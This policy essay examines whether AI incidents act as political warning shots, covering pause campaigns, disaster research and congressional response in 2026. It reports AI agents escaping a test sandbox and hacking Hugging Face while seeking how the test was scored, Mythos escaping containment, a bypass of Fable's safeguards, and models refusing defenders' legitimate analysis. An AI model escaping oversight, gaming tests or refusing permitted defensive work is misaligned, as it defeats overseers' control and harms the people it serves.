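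Whatever the cause, officeholders began using much stronger language. On September 9 Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wrote of "a blind race to build a death machine". Murphy's statement is better evidence than Romney's of what a politician can say, because Murphy still holds office, although he does not face voters again until 2030. Even the Free Beacon, a conservative outlet that opposes a pause, wrote that AI's biggest supporters and critics seemed to agree that companies should stop developing more advanced AI until they understand how the technology will develop. The first formal result was a modest, voluntary accord that company leaders signed with Trump at the end of September.

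### Warnings as advertising

When a company warns that its product is dangerous, it also tells people that the product is powerful. The law professor Kate Klonick raises this objection about the Hugging Face attack in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (2026). OpenAI described models so capable and determined that they fought their way out of a test environment. Several security specialists suspected instead that OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards for the test and then built the environment badly. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its version of events suited its interest in promoting its product.

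Klonick argues that legislators who accept OpenAI's version of the attack choose the wrong remedy, though she does not claim that the company staged it. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of the House announced a bill requiring large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. She would prefer compulsory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain their models, and liability for harm to others. People who don't believe in rogue AI can still support those rules if they think companies cut corners.

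Coxon answered the objection in advance, writing that his post was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives tone down their fears in public. Such a warning is poor advertising, since it invites politicians to restrict the product. Elmore describes how David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who had fought regulation, shared, with the caption "Yes", an article arguing that AI development should stop at once if the chief executives' warnings are true. Sacks may have been calling the executives' bluff, but a company gains little from a warning that prompts that response.

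The reply works better for some warnings than for others. Coxon gave up his job, and Hubinger criticised his own employer in public. OpenAI and Anthropic risked far less by endorsing a letter that asks the government to develop tools for later. Hubinger probably meant his distinction between safe present models and immensely powerful future ones as a caution, but it is also what a company selling shares would like investors to hear. A warning can be sincere and still help sales, so its effect on the share price doesn't show whether the danger is real. The suspicion does affect how politicians react, though. One AI safety advocate who regularly briefs ministers' staff in Europe says they still ask whether it is all just hype.

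### Members of Congress who talk about AGI

The same advocate reported in mid-2026 that 40 sitting members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, and that the number was doubling about every 5.5 months. A majority of Congress's 535 voting members is 268, or 6.7 times as many. If that rate held, reaching a majority would take about 2.7 doublings, or 15 months, so most members would have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by the autumn of 2027.

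The doubling time of 5.5 months is doubtful, though. If the handful in early 2023 was five members, the number doubled three times in about 40 months, or roughly once every 13 months. At that rate, reaching a majority would take three years. The 5.5-month figure can only describe a recent burst, and growth usually slows once the most interested people have joined. However, the count predates the September resignations, which may have sped up growth again.

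Politicians who talk about AGI don't necessarily support strong measures. The advocate ranks politicians by how far they have moved from hearing about the danger to acting on it, and puts only about three members of Congress at the highest level. They are Sanders and the two senators behind a bill to require tests before release, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal.

Some members of Congress who take AGI seriously want to build it faster. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts roughly 20 members who take AGI seriously. Its author used one AI model to search for every member's public statements and another to score them, and warns that the results are noisy. The list includes two Republican representatives, Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, whose only stated concern about AGI is that China might build it first. Persuading more members like them that AGI is near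 could increase opposition to a pause.

Members of Congress can also raise the subject at little political risk, by asking a question. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat at a 2025 House hearing on competition with China, played a clip from the film *The Matrix* and warned of a rogue AI army, according to Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes a Republican at the same hearing, Dusty Johnson, who suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. According to an account published by Rep. Min's office, another Republican, Eli Crane, asked the panel at a House roundtable whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Such a question might have embarrassed a member a few years earlier, though none of the three committed himself to a policy by speaking.

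### Asking for the strong measure or the feasible one

Connor Leahy and his co-author Gabe wrote their 2023 post to attack an argument they kept hearing from AI safety experts. The experts argued, roughly, that stopping progress towards AGI would be best but was politically impossible, and that anyone who asked for it would lose credibility on smaller measures. They concluded that experts should ask for the smaller measures and keep quiet about the rest.

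Leahy and Gabe call this lying, because it predictably leads people to believe something false, and they argue that it also backfires. Their example is the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards as its models become more capable. Many experts praised these policies in public while believing, according to the post, that in a saner world all progress towards AGI would stop. Politicians heard only the praise, concluded that the experts thought AGI development could acceptably continue, and treated people who wanted to stop it as a fringe. Leahy and Gabe argue that people who feel constrained by the Overton window, the range of views considered acceptable in public, are themselves what keeps it in place.

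One reader of the post objected that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, provided they don't deny wanting $20. Another asked whether most people at the AI companies and at their main charitable funder believed that progress should stop. If most did not, Leahy and Gabe were treating honest disagreement as concealment. This is a serious weakness in any argument from preference falsification, because outsiders can't tell whether someone is hiding a view or doesn't hold it.

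Campaigners sometimes hold back deliberately. The advocate who counted members of Congress describes a submission that about ten organisations made jointly to an international consultation. Most of them had called for "red lines" that AI must never cross, but the submission referred to unacceptable risks without naming any, because its drafters feared that officials would otherwise stop reading.

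Several groups now ask outright for strong measures. PauseAI organises protests, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did technical research on AI safety for two decades, now campaigns for an international halt. Leahy became US director of ControlAI, which asks legislators to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI says it has held more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff and helped citizens send over 195,000 messages. Those figures measure effort rather than results. ControlAI came closer to a result in Canada, where one organiser working alone recruited members of parliament from several parties to sign its statement, and hearings on superintelligence followed.

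Other groups ask for what they think can pass. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants compulsory audits for all developers of frontier models, and its director of US policy, Nat Purser, told AP that she saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress". The case for this approach is that a bill needs votes from members who find talk of extinction absurd, and an audit rule can win some of them. The best example of the approach is the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which made a careful request that over a thousand insiders signed. But agreement is worth less when a request is easy to accept. *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, welcomes the letter but says it doesn't go far enough. Its author had once made "build a pause button" his main recommendation, but gave it up after deciding that its chief appeal was that nobody could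 object to it.

The two approaches might help each other. One theory is that the more extreme part of a movement, called its radical flank, makes the rest of the movement look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in 2022 in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change. In each experiment, all participants read the same description of a moderate group. They also read about a second group in the same movement, whose tactics and agenda were each either moderate or radical.

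Participants supported a moderate group more when another group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. They saw the moderates as less radical by comparison and identified with them more. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

These experiments weaken a popular argument in AI policy, that demanding a ban makes audits look moderate. ControlAI and PauseAI have a radical agenda but use lawful tactics, and a radical agenda alone made no difference in the experiments. Switching to harsher tactics would create another problem, because Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in six experiments in 2020 that groups lose support when they use such tactics.

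Radical protest seems to help moderate groups only a little outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protest. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. The study had no comparison group that missed the news, so something else could have caused part of the rise.

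The experiments tested ordinary people's support for a group, not how a legislator treats an audit bill when a ban has also been proposed. Experts who actually want the strong measure still have a reason to ask for it openly, because legislators otherwise can't know how many experts want it.

### The nuclear freeze

Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign in the first week of December 2026 to halt all frontier AI development, and modelled it on the American nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, started the freeze campaign in 1980 with a four-page call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, while keeping the weapons they had. She expected the demand to be popular because it was simple and neither side would have to stop alone.

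The nuclear freeze movement grew extremely fast, as The Nation's *Freeze AI!* recounts. The article comes from a book that argues for stopping AI, so its author has a reason to present the freeze as a success, but the main facts are not in dispute. In November 1980, a freeze proposal won 59 percent of the vote in three districts of western Massachusetts. In June 1982, about a million people rallied for a freeze in New York. Similar proposals then passed almost everywhere they were on the ballot, in places with about a third of the American electorate. In polls, 70 percent or more supported a freeze.

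Salience rose later and more suddenly. In December 1983, 24 percent of Americans told Gallup that nuclear war was the country's most important problem, nearly four times the share in July. About 100 million people had just watched *The Day After*, a television film about the aftermath of a nuclear war. A freeze activist had run much of the film's publicity without telling the network.

The movement did not get a freeze. The House passed a resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but it was symbolic, and that month the House also voted to fund a new nuclear missile, the MX. The Senate rejected a freeze that autumn. Ronald Reagan had meanwhile borrowed the movement's language, telling protesters in a radio address, "I'm with you". The freeze had won in districts Reagan carried, but by 1984 it was one party's demand, and every major Democratic candidate for president endorsed it. Reagan then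 beat the Democratic nominee in 49 states. Randy Kehler, who had put the first proposals on the ballot, came to regret the alliance with politicians who were using the freeze to attack Reagan.

It is harder to say whether the movement helped bring about the arms cuts that followed. In 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles, and over the following decades both countries' arsenals shrank by more than 80 percent. The historian Henry Maar credits public pressure as well as the two leaders. There is some support for this in Reagan's diary, where he wrote that *The Day After* had left him "greatly depressed" and that there must never be a nuclear war. But Gorbachev came to power only in 1985, after the movement had peaked, and most of the cuts came after the Cold War ended.

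Conservatives draw the opposite lesson. *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (Rothman, 2026) repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Critics argue that a freeze would have stopped the United States from placing in Europe the new missiles that it later traded away in the 1987 treaty. If they are right, the movement may have done more good by pressuring Reagan than it would have by winning.

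Irreplaceable's campaign starts from a much weaker position than the freeze had by 1982. AI was at 1 percent on the same Gallup question in September 2026. Hundreds of PauseAI supporters have marched in Britain, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Irreplaceable's demand for a freeze is also new. In August its website asked for "a slowdown", and by October it was calling for a national walkout to "Freeze AI Now".

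Its coalition is also narrower than the freeze's, which united Catholic bishops, retired admirals, trade unions and people who wanted to balance the budget. The partners for Irreplaceable's walkout include a nurses' union and Public Citizen, a consumer group, but most are progressive organisations such as the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement. Voters of both parties say AI is moving too fast, so a broader coalition is possible. If the campaign becomes a Democratic cause, it could repeat the freeze's experience of 1984.

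Forsberg's demand also addressed the fear of falling behind, because it required the Soviet Union to stop too. Aroneanu told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. That is a reason for Americans to pause, but a worried voter still wouldn't know what China would do in the meantime. Even with a bilateral demand and a million people in the streets, seven years passed between Forsberg's call and the first treaty that cut nuclear weapons.

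## Whether warning shots lead to action

Many people who want strong AI measures hope for a "warning shot", an incident that frightens politicians into acting but stops well short of catastrophe. They hope this would be quicker than a campaign like the nuclear freeze. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that some security experts used to say AI rules would have to wait for a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant. The first serious test of the hope for a warning shot came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked another company.

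### What research on disasters supports

Political scientists call such shocks focusing events. The standard work, Birkland's *After Disaster*, covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defines a potential focusing event as an event that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible harm, mainly affects one place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at about the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand which events will hold people's attention.

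Birkland (1998) found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that most such events change which issues dominate a policy area. Surprise helps people who want change, because defenders of the existing policy have no time to prepare their account of what happened. But then advocates of change try to draw wider attention to the issue, while defenders try to contain it.

Congress had been deadlocked over oil spills for years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act about 17 months later. School shootings usually don't end the deadlock over guns, and Sandy Hook didn't. On bitterly contested issues, each side fills the debate with its own version of the problem, according to DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) in *During Disaster*. They also cite research that a single event rarely opens a policy window and that officials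 more often act after several similar events.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained in 1993 why policy can stay the same for decades and then change abruptly. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) presents their theory, punctuated equilibrium, as filling a gap in Kingdon's account, which doesn't easily explain the long periods without change. A small circle of officials and interest groups holds a "policy monopoly" for as long as everyone else accepts its description of the issue, often as technical or already solved, and leaves the issue alone. When a rival description catches on, outsiders take the issue to other "venues", such as courts, different committees or another level of government. American policy on nuclear power and tobacco changed this way. The change need not come from one event (Cairney, *Punctuated Equilibrium*, 2011), and it can go on for years.

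On both accounts an event is only an opening. Organised people have to use it, and their opponents can use it too.

### The argument from COVID-19

Nate Soares, who heads MIRI, thinks governments would waste the chance to act after a warning shot. His *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) treats the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, as a practice run for AI. Soares argues that a sane response would have included a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more deadly to study them. In his view, a ban should have been easy because governments fund much of the work and only a few researchers care about it, yet none was in sight nearly three years after the outbreak. He expected governments to do worse on AI because companies have far more money at stake and the case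 for expecting catastrophe is more abstract.

Readers replied that governments had dealt with other threats, sometimes before anyone was hurt. Governments repaired old computer systems before the year 2000, helped secure the former Soviet Union's nuclear weapons and set up a system to track asteroids. One of Soares's defenders answered that AGI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

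COVID-19 may also be a poor test. It built up over weeks, spread worldwide, and was known to officials before the public, so DeLeo and colleagues conclude that it doesn't fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event. But *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* calls it a prime example, though one clouded by misinformation and polarisation. Either way, the pandemic got Congress's attention. Between March and August 2020, Congress passed eleven COVID laws, one of them worth $2 trillion. They paid for tests, treatment and economic relief, but none was designed to prevent the next pandemic. An AI incident could likewise bring money for repairs and better defences while companies go on building more capable models.

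Soares's example now partly counts against his argument. By summer 2026 the US government had banned federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, although others may still fund it, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #179 Part 2*. This restriction on one country's grants falls far short of a worldwide ban, and it came about six years after the pandemic began. A similar delay after an AI incident could easily be longer than the time left before AGI.

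### What an event needs

Elmore, the PauseAI US organiser, thinks people will misread most shocks unless campaigners have prepared them. In her account, an event works as a warning when a person already believes that such an event would show that AI is dangerous and needs urgent action, recognises it quickly when it happens, and sees from it something they can do next.

For Elmore, ChatGPT met all three. She knew enough linguistics to have firm ideas about what computers couldn't do, and within months of seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation, she had left her job and founded PauseAI US. She contrasts this with a hypothetical case in which an AI kills thousands of intensive-care patients, but one hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have settled on an explanation and moved on. Elmore recruits campaigners for a living, so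 she has an interest in concluding that recruiting must come first, but the research on school shootings also supports that conclusion.

In 2026, researchers who favour an immediate halt to frontier AI development published a longer checklist on LessWrong. For a warning shot to lead to effective action, they want it to be:

- likely, meaning that it could plausibly happen given what people know now;
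- timely, so that prevention is still possible afterwards;
- visceral, so that people feel it. Queues for petrol do more than a brilliant attack that nobody notices;
- sudden, because people get used to harm that grows slowly;
- unexpected, so that people have to rethink what they believed;
- attributed to AI, whether or not AI was really responsible;
- a cause of backlash against AI development, rather than of demand for more AI as protection;
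- matched by an available response, with a finished proposal and people in a position to push it.

An event could be likely to meet each of the eight conditions and still be unlikely to meet them all. If it had an 80 percent chance of meeting each one, and the conditions were independent, it would have about a 17 percent chance of meeting all eight. The actual chance would be higher because some conditions tend to go together, such as being sudden and being visceral.

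The researchers left the last condition aside and graded several kinds of event on the others. A pandemic that began with AI's help would be visceral and sudden. But investigators might never prove AI's part in it, just as they still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. Frightened people would probably also want AI to help find a vaccine, and the pandemic could exhaust governments without slowing the AI companies much.

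Military uses of AI seem unlikely to provoke a backlash. AI has entered command systems gradually and mostly out of public view. Footage of armed robots is frightening, but the robots have spread gradually without any worldwide reaction, and people may blame the police force or the manufacturer rather than AI itself. Ukraine's generals credit robots with saving soldiers' lives, which makes other countries want them. A sudden advance in drone software might alarm generals, but they would probably respond by buying it.

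A cyberattack on critical infrastructure looked somewhat more likely to lead to action. In 2021, criminals attacked the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline and caused fuel shortages across the southeastern United States. They didn't use AI, but if someone did in a similar attack, investigators could often establish its role. However, people already expect cyberattacks, and the obvious remedy is to use AI for defence. If a hostile state were behind the attack, the public would be angry with that state. The researchers concluded that there may well be no warning shot that brings an adequate response, and that nobody should wait for one.

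However, they count a response as adequate only if it prevents anyone from building superintelligence. An incident that led to compulsory audits would fail by that standard, even though it would move the Overton window a good deal. They also left cases of AI systems escaping human control for later work, and the Hugging Face attack was closer to those cases than to anything they graded.

### Would a disaster change sceptics' minds?

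In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven sceptics of AI risk, mostly "superforecasters" with strong records of predicting events, and eleven experts who were worried about it. Over eight weeks they read, argued and made forecasts, including the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the worried experts' fell from 25 to 20 percent.

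When the participants also considered a hypothetical series of AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion in damage, the sceptics' estimate rose only to 0.25 percent.

That looks like proof that nothing would persuade them, but the arithmetic allows another reading. Write C for the catastrophe and D for the earlier disaster. By Bayes' rule,

P(C | D) = P(C) × P(D | C) / P(D)

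Since P(D | C) can't exceed 1, learning of the disaster can multiply the estimate by at most 1/P(D). A sceptic who already gave the disaster a 40 percent chance could raise an estimate of 0.10 percent to at most 0.25 percent, even if certain that any catastrophe would begin this way. The $10 billion threshold isn't high, since the White House estimated that a single cyberattack in 2017, NotPetya, did about that much damage. A small change in the sceptics' estimate may therefore mean that they already thought such a disaster fairly likely.

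People's estimates of extinction risk are also a poor guide to which policies they support. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that one sceptic thought a 1 percent chance of most of humanity dying deserves the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. People may even become less afraid after a disaster if they expect it to bring strict rules. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention after the release of GPT-4. In *Conditional Trees*, a related forecasting project, the question that superforecasters found most informative was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual.

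The sceptics' estimate would rise much more, to about 1 percent, if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. This hypothetical involved no deaths, yet it affected them more than the disaster did. The evidence is weak because there were only eleven sceptics, but it fits what happened in 2026.

### Mythos and the other early incidents

AI had caused several serious incidents before July 2026. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from that August, argues that hardly anyone acted on them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful operations. The news made front pages, but Congress held only one hearing, which also covered quantum computing. That winter an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions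 of records. On July 1 the security firm Sysdig described what it believed were the first ransomware attacks that AI ran from start to finish, and few people outside the specialist press noticed.

Officials in Washington did react to Claude Mythos Preview, but they concentrated on what hackers could do with such a model. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and said it was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. In testing, the model had also escaped its closed environment and posted on public web pages without being instructed to. The escape was described deep inside a 244-page document and drew little reaction.

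Financial regulators worried about attacks on banks, and the heads of the National Security Agency and the CIA expressed grave concern. In early June Trump ordered federal agencies to strengthen their networks and create a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. The order invited companies to hand over models 30 days before release but ruled out compulsory licensing. Kahn and Forlini report that later that week the government put export controls on Mythos and on Fable, its more restricted public version, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to switch off both models for everyone, including its own staff. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards and agreed to help grade such failures in future.

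Mythos would do poorly on the LessWrong checklist, because ordinary people had felt no harm and there was little public backlash. Yet it led to the most forceful government action of the period, the shutdown of a leading model within days. Officials didn't need public anger to act, because they saw a familiar problem, had agencies responsible for it and already had the legal power. The speed is encouraging, but the action was aimed at the problem officials saw, which was misuse by hackers. Neither condition for lifting the controls dealt with whether Anthropic could keep a model from acting on its own.

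### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Without being told to, agents running on them got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later found that the agents mainly seemed to be looking for how the test was scored, not for its answers, as early reports had said. By METR's count, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI identified its own models on July 21. Anthropic then checked its records and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations. Meta disclosed another case on August 6.

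On the LessWrong checklist, the incident does well on some conditions and poorly on others.

| Condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Met | It happened |
| Timely | Unclear | It came before AGI, but nobody knows by how long |
| Visceral | Weak | Nobody died and no public service failed |
| Sudden | Met | Most people learned of it in a single week |
| Unexpected | Partly met | It surprised many officials, though researchers had predicted it |
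| Attributed to AI | Met | OpenAI said its own models did it, though critics blamed careless testing |
| Backlash | Mixed | Some people wanted stricter rules, others wanted more open models |
| Response available | Partly met | Disclosure and shutdown bills came quickly, but the means to enforce a pause did not exist |

People immediately disagreed about what the attack meant for policy on open models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said American models had refused to help his staff analyse the attack because their safeguards misclassified the request as hacking. The staff used GLM-5.2 instead, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. Delangue concluded that defenders need open models without restrictions. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University wanted the government to support American open models, while Robert Trager of Oxford expected governments to restrict them.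 Scott Alexander points out in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that Delangue's company depends on open models, and that GLM-5.2 only helped to reconstruct the attack after it had succeeded.

People also disagreed about what the modest damage meant. The economist Tyler Cowen took a milder view than most, which Alexander compared to taking comfort because the first symptom of cancer is a slight cough.

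### The response, week by week

In the week after OpenAI's disclosure, Representative Casar called for compulsory independent testing, incident reports and international cooperation. Leahy told Fortune that people he had spoken to in Washington were "freaking out quite a bit".

The following week, employees of AI companies published their "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Altman said the security incident was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that OpenAI had paused training. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, a 15-page bill that would require large developers to be able to shut their models down. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, also a Democrat and a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would turn existing state disclosure rules into federal law and add an emergency shutdown power, but it would also permanently override the states.

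Altman was in Washington around the same time to show officials a new model. When reporters asked whether the attack had come up in his meetings, he said "not really". He had good reason to play it down, but if he was right, many legislators weren't very interested in an event that others were calling historic.

On August 3 the leaders of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked Altman for a briefing. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general separately told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, which they called "unprecedented and alarming". Under Baumgartner and Jones's theory, these letters may matter more than their mild demands suggest. Until then, the White House and a few technology advisers had largely set federal AI policy and described it as a race for innovation. The subcommittee and the attorneys general were treating AI as a question of negligence, and the attorneys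 general can investigate without waiting for Congress.

Polls showed little change in public opinion, and neither bill had become law by autumn. But it is too early to call the warning shot a failure. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill is a fair comparison, and if Congress took as long to act as it did after that spill, an AI law would arrive in December 2027.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that this incident drew attention because the companies said it mattered, while the Mexican attack reached the public through little-known security firms. That can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic had publicised the Chinese operation just as prominently and interest disappeared within a month. People had chosen the targets in that operation, whereas the models at Hugging Face acted without instructions, which is much closer to what sceptics in the 2023 study said would change their minds.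 The incident also followed several others. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge thought it might not lead to regulation by itself but would count for more because it came so soon after Mythos, which broadly fits the research on repeated disasters.

### What moved politics in the autumn

The incident, the insiders' warnings, the election and the cost of data centers could each have contributed to the stronger language in September and the local votes in November, but probably not equally to both.

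Data-center costs are a good explanation for the local votes but a poor one for the talk of losing control of AI. Mowshowitz, who takes the extinction risk very seriously, complains that people oppose data centers "almost entirely for the wrong reasons". The election can't have motivated Senator Murphy, who wasn't on the ballot, or the heads of companies.

The effects of the incident and of the insiders' statements are harder to separate, because the attack influenced at least some of the insiders, including Coxon. Altman said in July, six weeks before Coxon spoke, that companies "may have to pace" development, which suggests that the incident had an effect of its own. But Hubinger might have spoken out even without the break-in, because he feared recursive self-improvement. Most plausibly, the attack mainly affected people who already followed AI closely, and they then alarmed the politicians.

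If a pollster asked the same question just before July 21 and again just before September 8, the results could show which date the change in opinion followed. The small rise in Gallup's open question between July and August hints that it followed July 21, but the rise rests on about a dozen respondents and could be chance. Polls in other countries would also help, because if support for a pause grew as much in Canada or Germany as in the United States, the midterms couldn't be the main cause.

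Researchers could also compare legislators. Suppose support for a testing bill rose from 10 to 25 percent among members whose districts were fighting over a data center, and from 10 to 22 percent among the rest. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the data center fights would account for about 3 points of the 15-point rise in the first group. In an experiment, researchers could randomly give congressional staff a report on the attack, an insider's resignation letter or a story about electricity bills, then ask which measures they would support.

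Most of the FRONTIER Act follows state laws that existed before the attack, so its drafters may have been waiting for an occasion to introduce it, as Kingdon's theory predicts. In January 2027, House members will be almost two years from their next election. If they take up the shutdown and testing bills again then, the midterms were probably not their main reason for supporting the bills.

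## Why public support has not become federal law

The Overton window can also move back. In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". When France hosted a meeting in the same series in February 2025, it was called the AI Action Summit, and the US vice president, JD Vance, told the delegates that he was not there to talk about AI safety. By then President Trump had revoked an order that President Biden issued just before Bletchley. The order, which was in force for less than 15 months, required developers to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of their safety tests.

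In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone gives several possible reasons for the change: new governments, other urgent priorities, and a growing sense that countries were competing over AI.

### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs described a more general pattern in 1972, using the environment as his example. In his "issue-attention cycle", only specialists worry about a problem at first. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is initially confident that the problem can be solved. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would pay. Some get discouraged, others get bored, and attention moves to another issue. After that, the problem gets only occasional attention, though usually more than before the cycle began.

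Downs thought an issue was likely to go through this cycle if most people don't suffer from the problem, its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it isn't exciting enough to hold attention. AI risk fits the first two conditions well but the third less well, because new models and incidents keep AI in the news.

The polls only partly support Downs, because concern about AI dipped after 2023 in Gallup's polls but hardly changed in Pew's. The change of president may explain the American reversal better than public boredom does. If Downs is right, the alarm of autumn 2026 could fade in 2027, before Congress finishes a bill. If the president matters most, the alarm could last and still produce little, because Trump's term runs until January 2029.

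Downs also noticed that organisations created during the enthusiastic stage tend to survive it. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and it still tests models, now as the AI Security Institute.

The US Senate achieved less in the same period. In 2023 its majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" for senators, with technology executives among the speakers. The forums led to a report that mostly recommended more funding for AI. Bipartisan bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that the secrecy contributed to this failure because neither the press nor the public learned why a law was needed. They had objected to the format at the time. Schumer blames Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

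### Competition with China

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would mean losing "our edge to China". He added that companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

This is a serious argument against the United States pausing alone. If Chinese developers are nine months behind and American ones stop for a year, the Chinese developers will be three months ahead when the Americans restart, assuming they keep going at the same speed. But an audit that delays a release by two weeks would use up little of a nine-month lead. Politicians who cite China against all binding rules are applying an argument about pauses to measures that cause much shorter delays.

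Fear of China also produces regulation when the rules deny China access to something. In January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block certain exports of advanced chips (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). In early December, negotiators from both parties agreed to attach that bill and two others on chips and chip-making equipment to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland).

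The Trump administration has been less consistent about China than Congress has. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By November the chip bills in Congress were already written and had support in both parties, much as Kingdon's theory would recommend.

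### Campaign money and lobbying

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in 2026. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Public First (not the polling firm of the same name) supports stricter rules, while Leading the Future wants a federal law that regulates AI lightly. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

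| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known donors | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president |
| Spending on the midterms | Over $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. A smaller group critical of AI, Guardrails Alliance, spent over $1 million against each of two candidates, and both lost.

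The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports from official records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law. By Bloomberg's figures, Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Bores lost even though his side spent more, but other legislators may still have taken his defeat as a warning that writing an AI law would make them a target.

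The victory also hurt the winning side, because OpenAI employees objected and Brockman withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million. By late October only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future and a linked group then spent over $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost too, although Trump had won the state by 18 points. Byron Donalds won the governorship of Florida after the network spent over $2 million on advertisements for him, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose.

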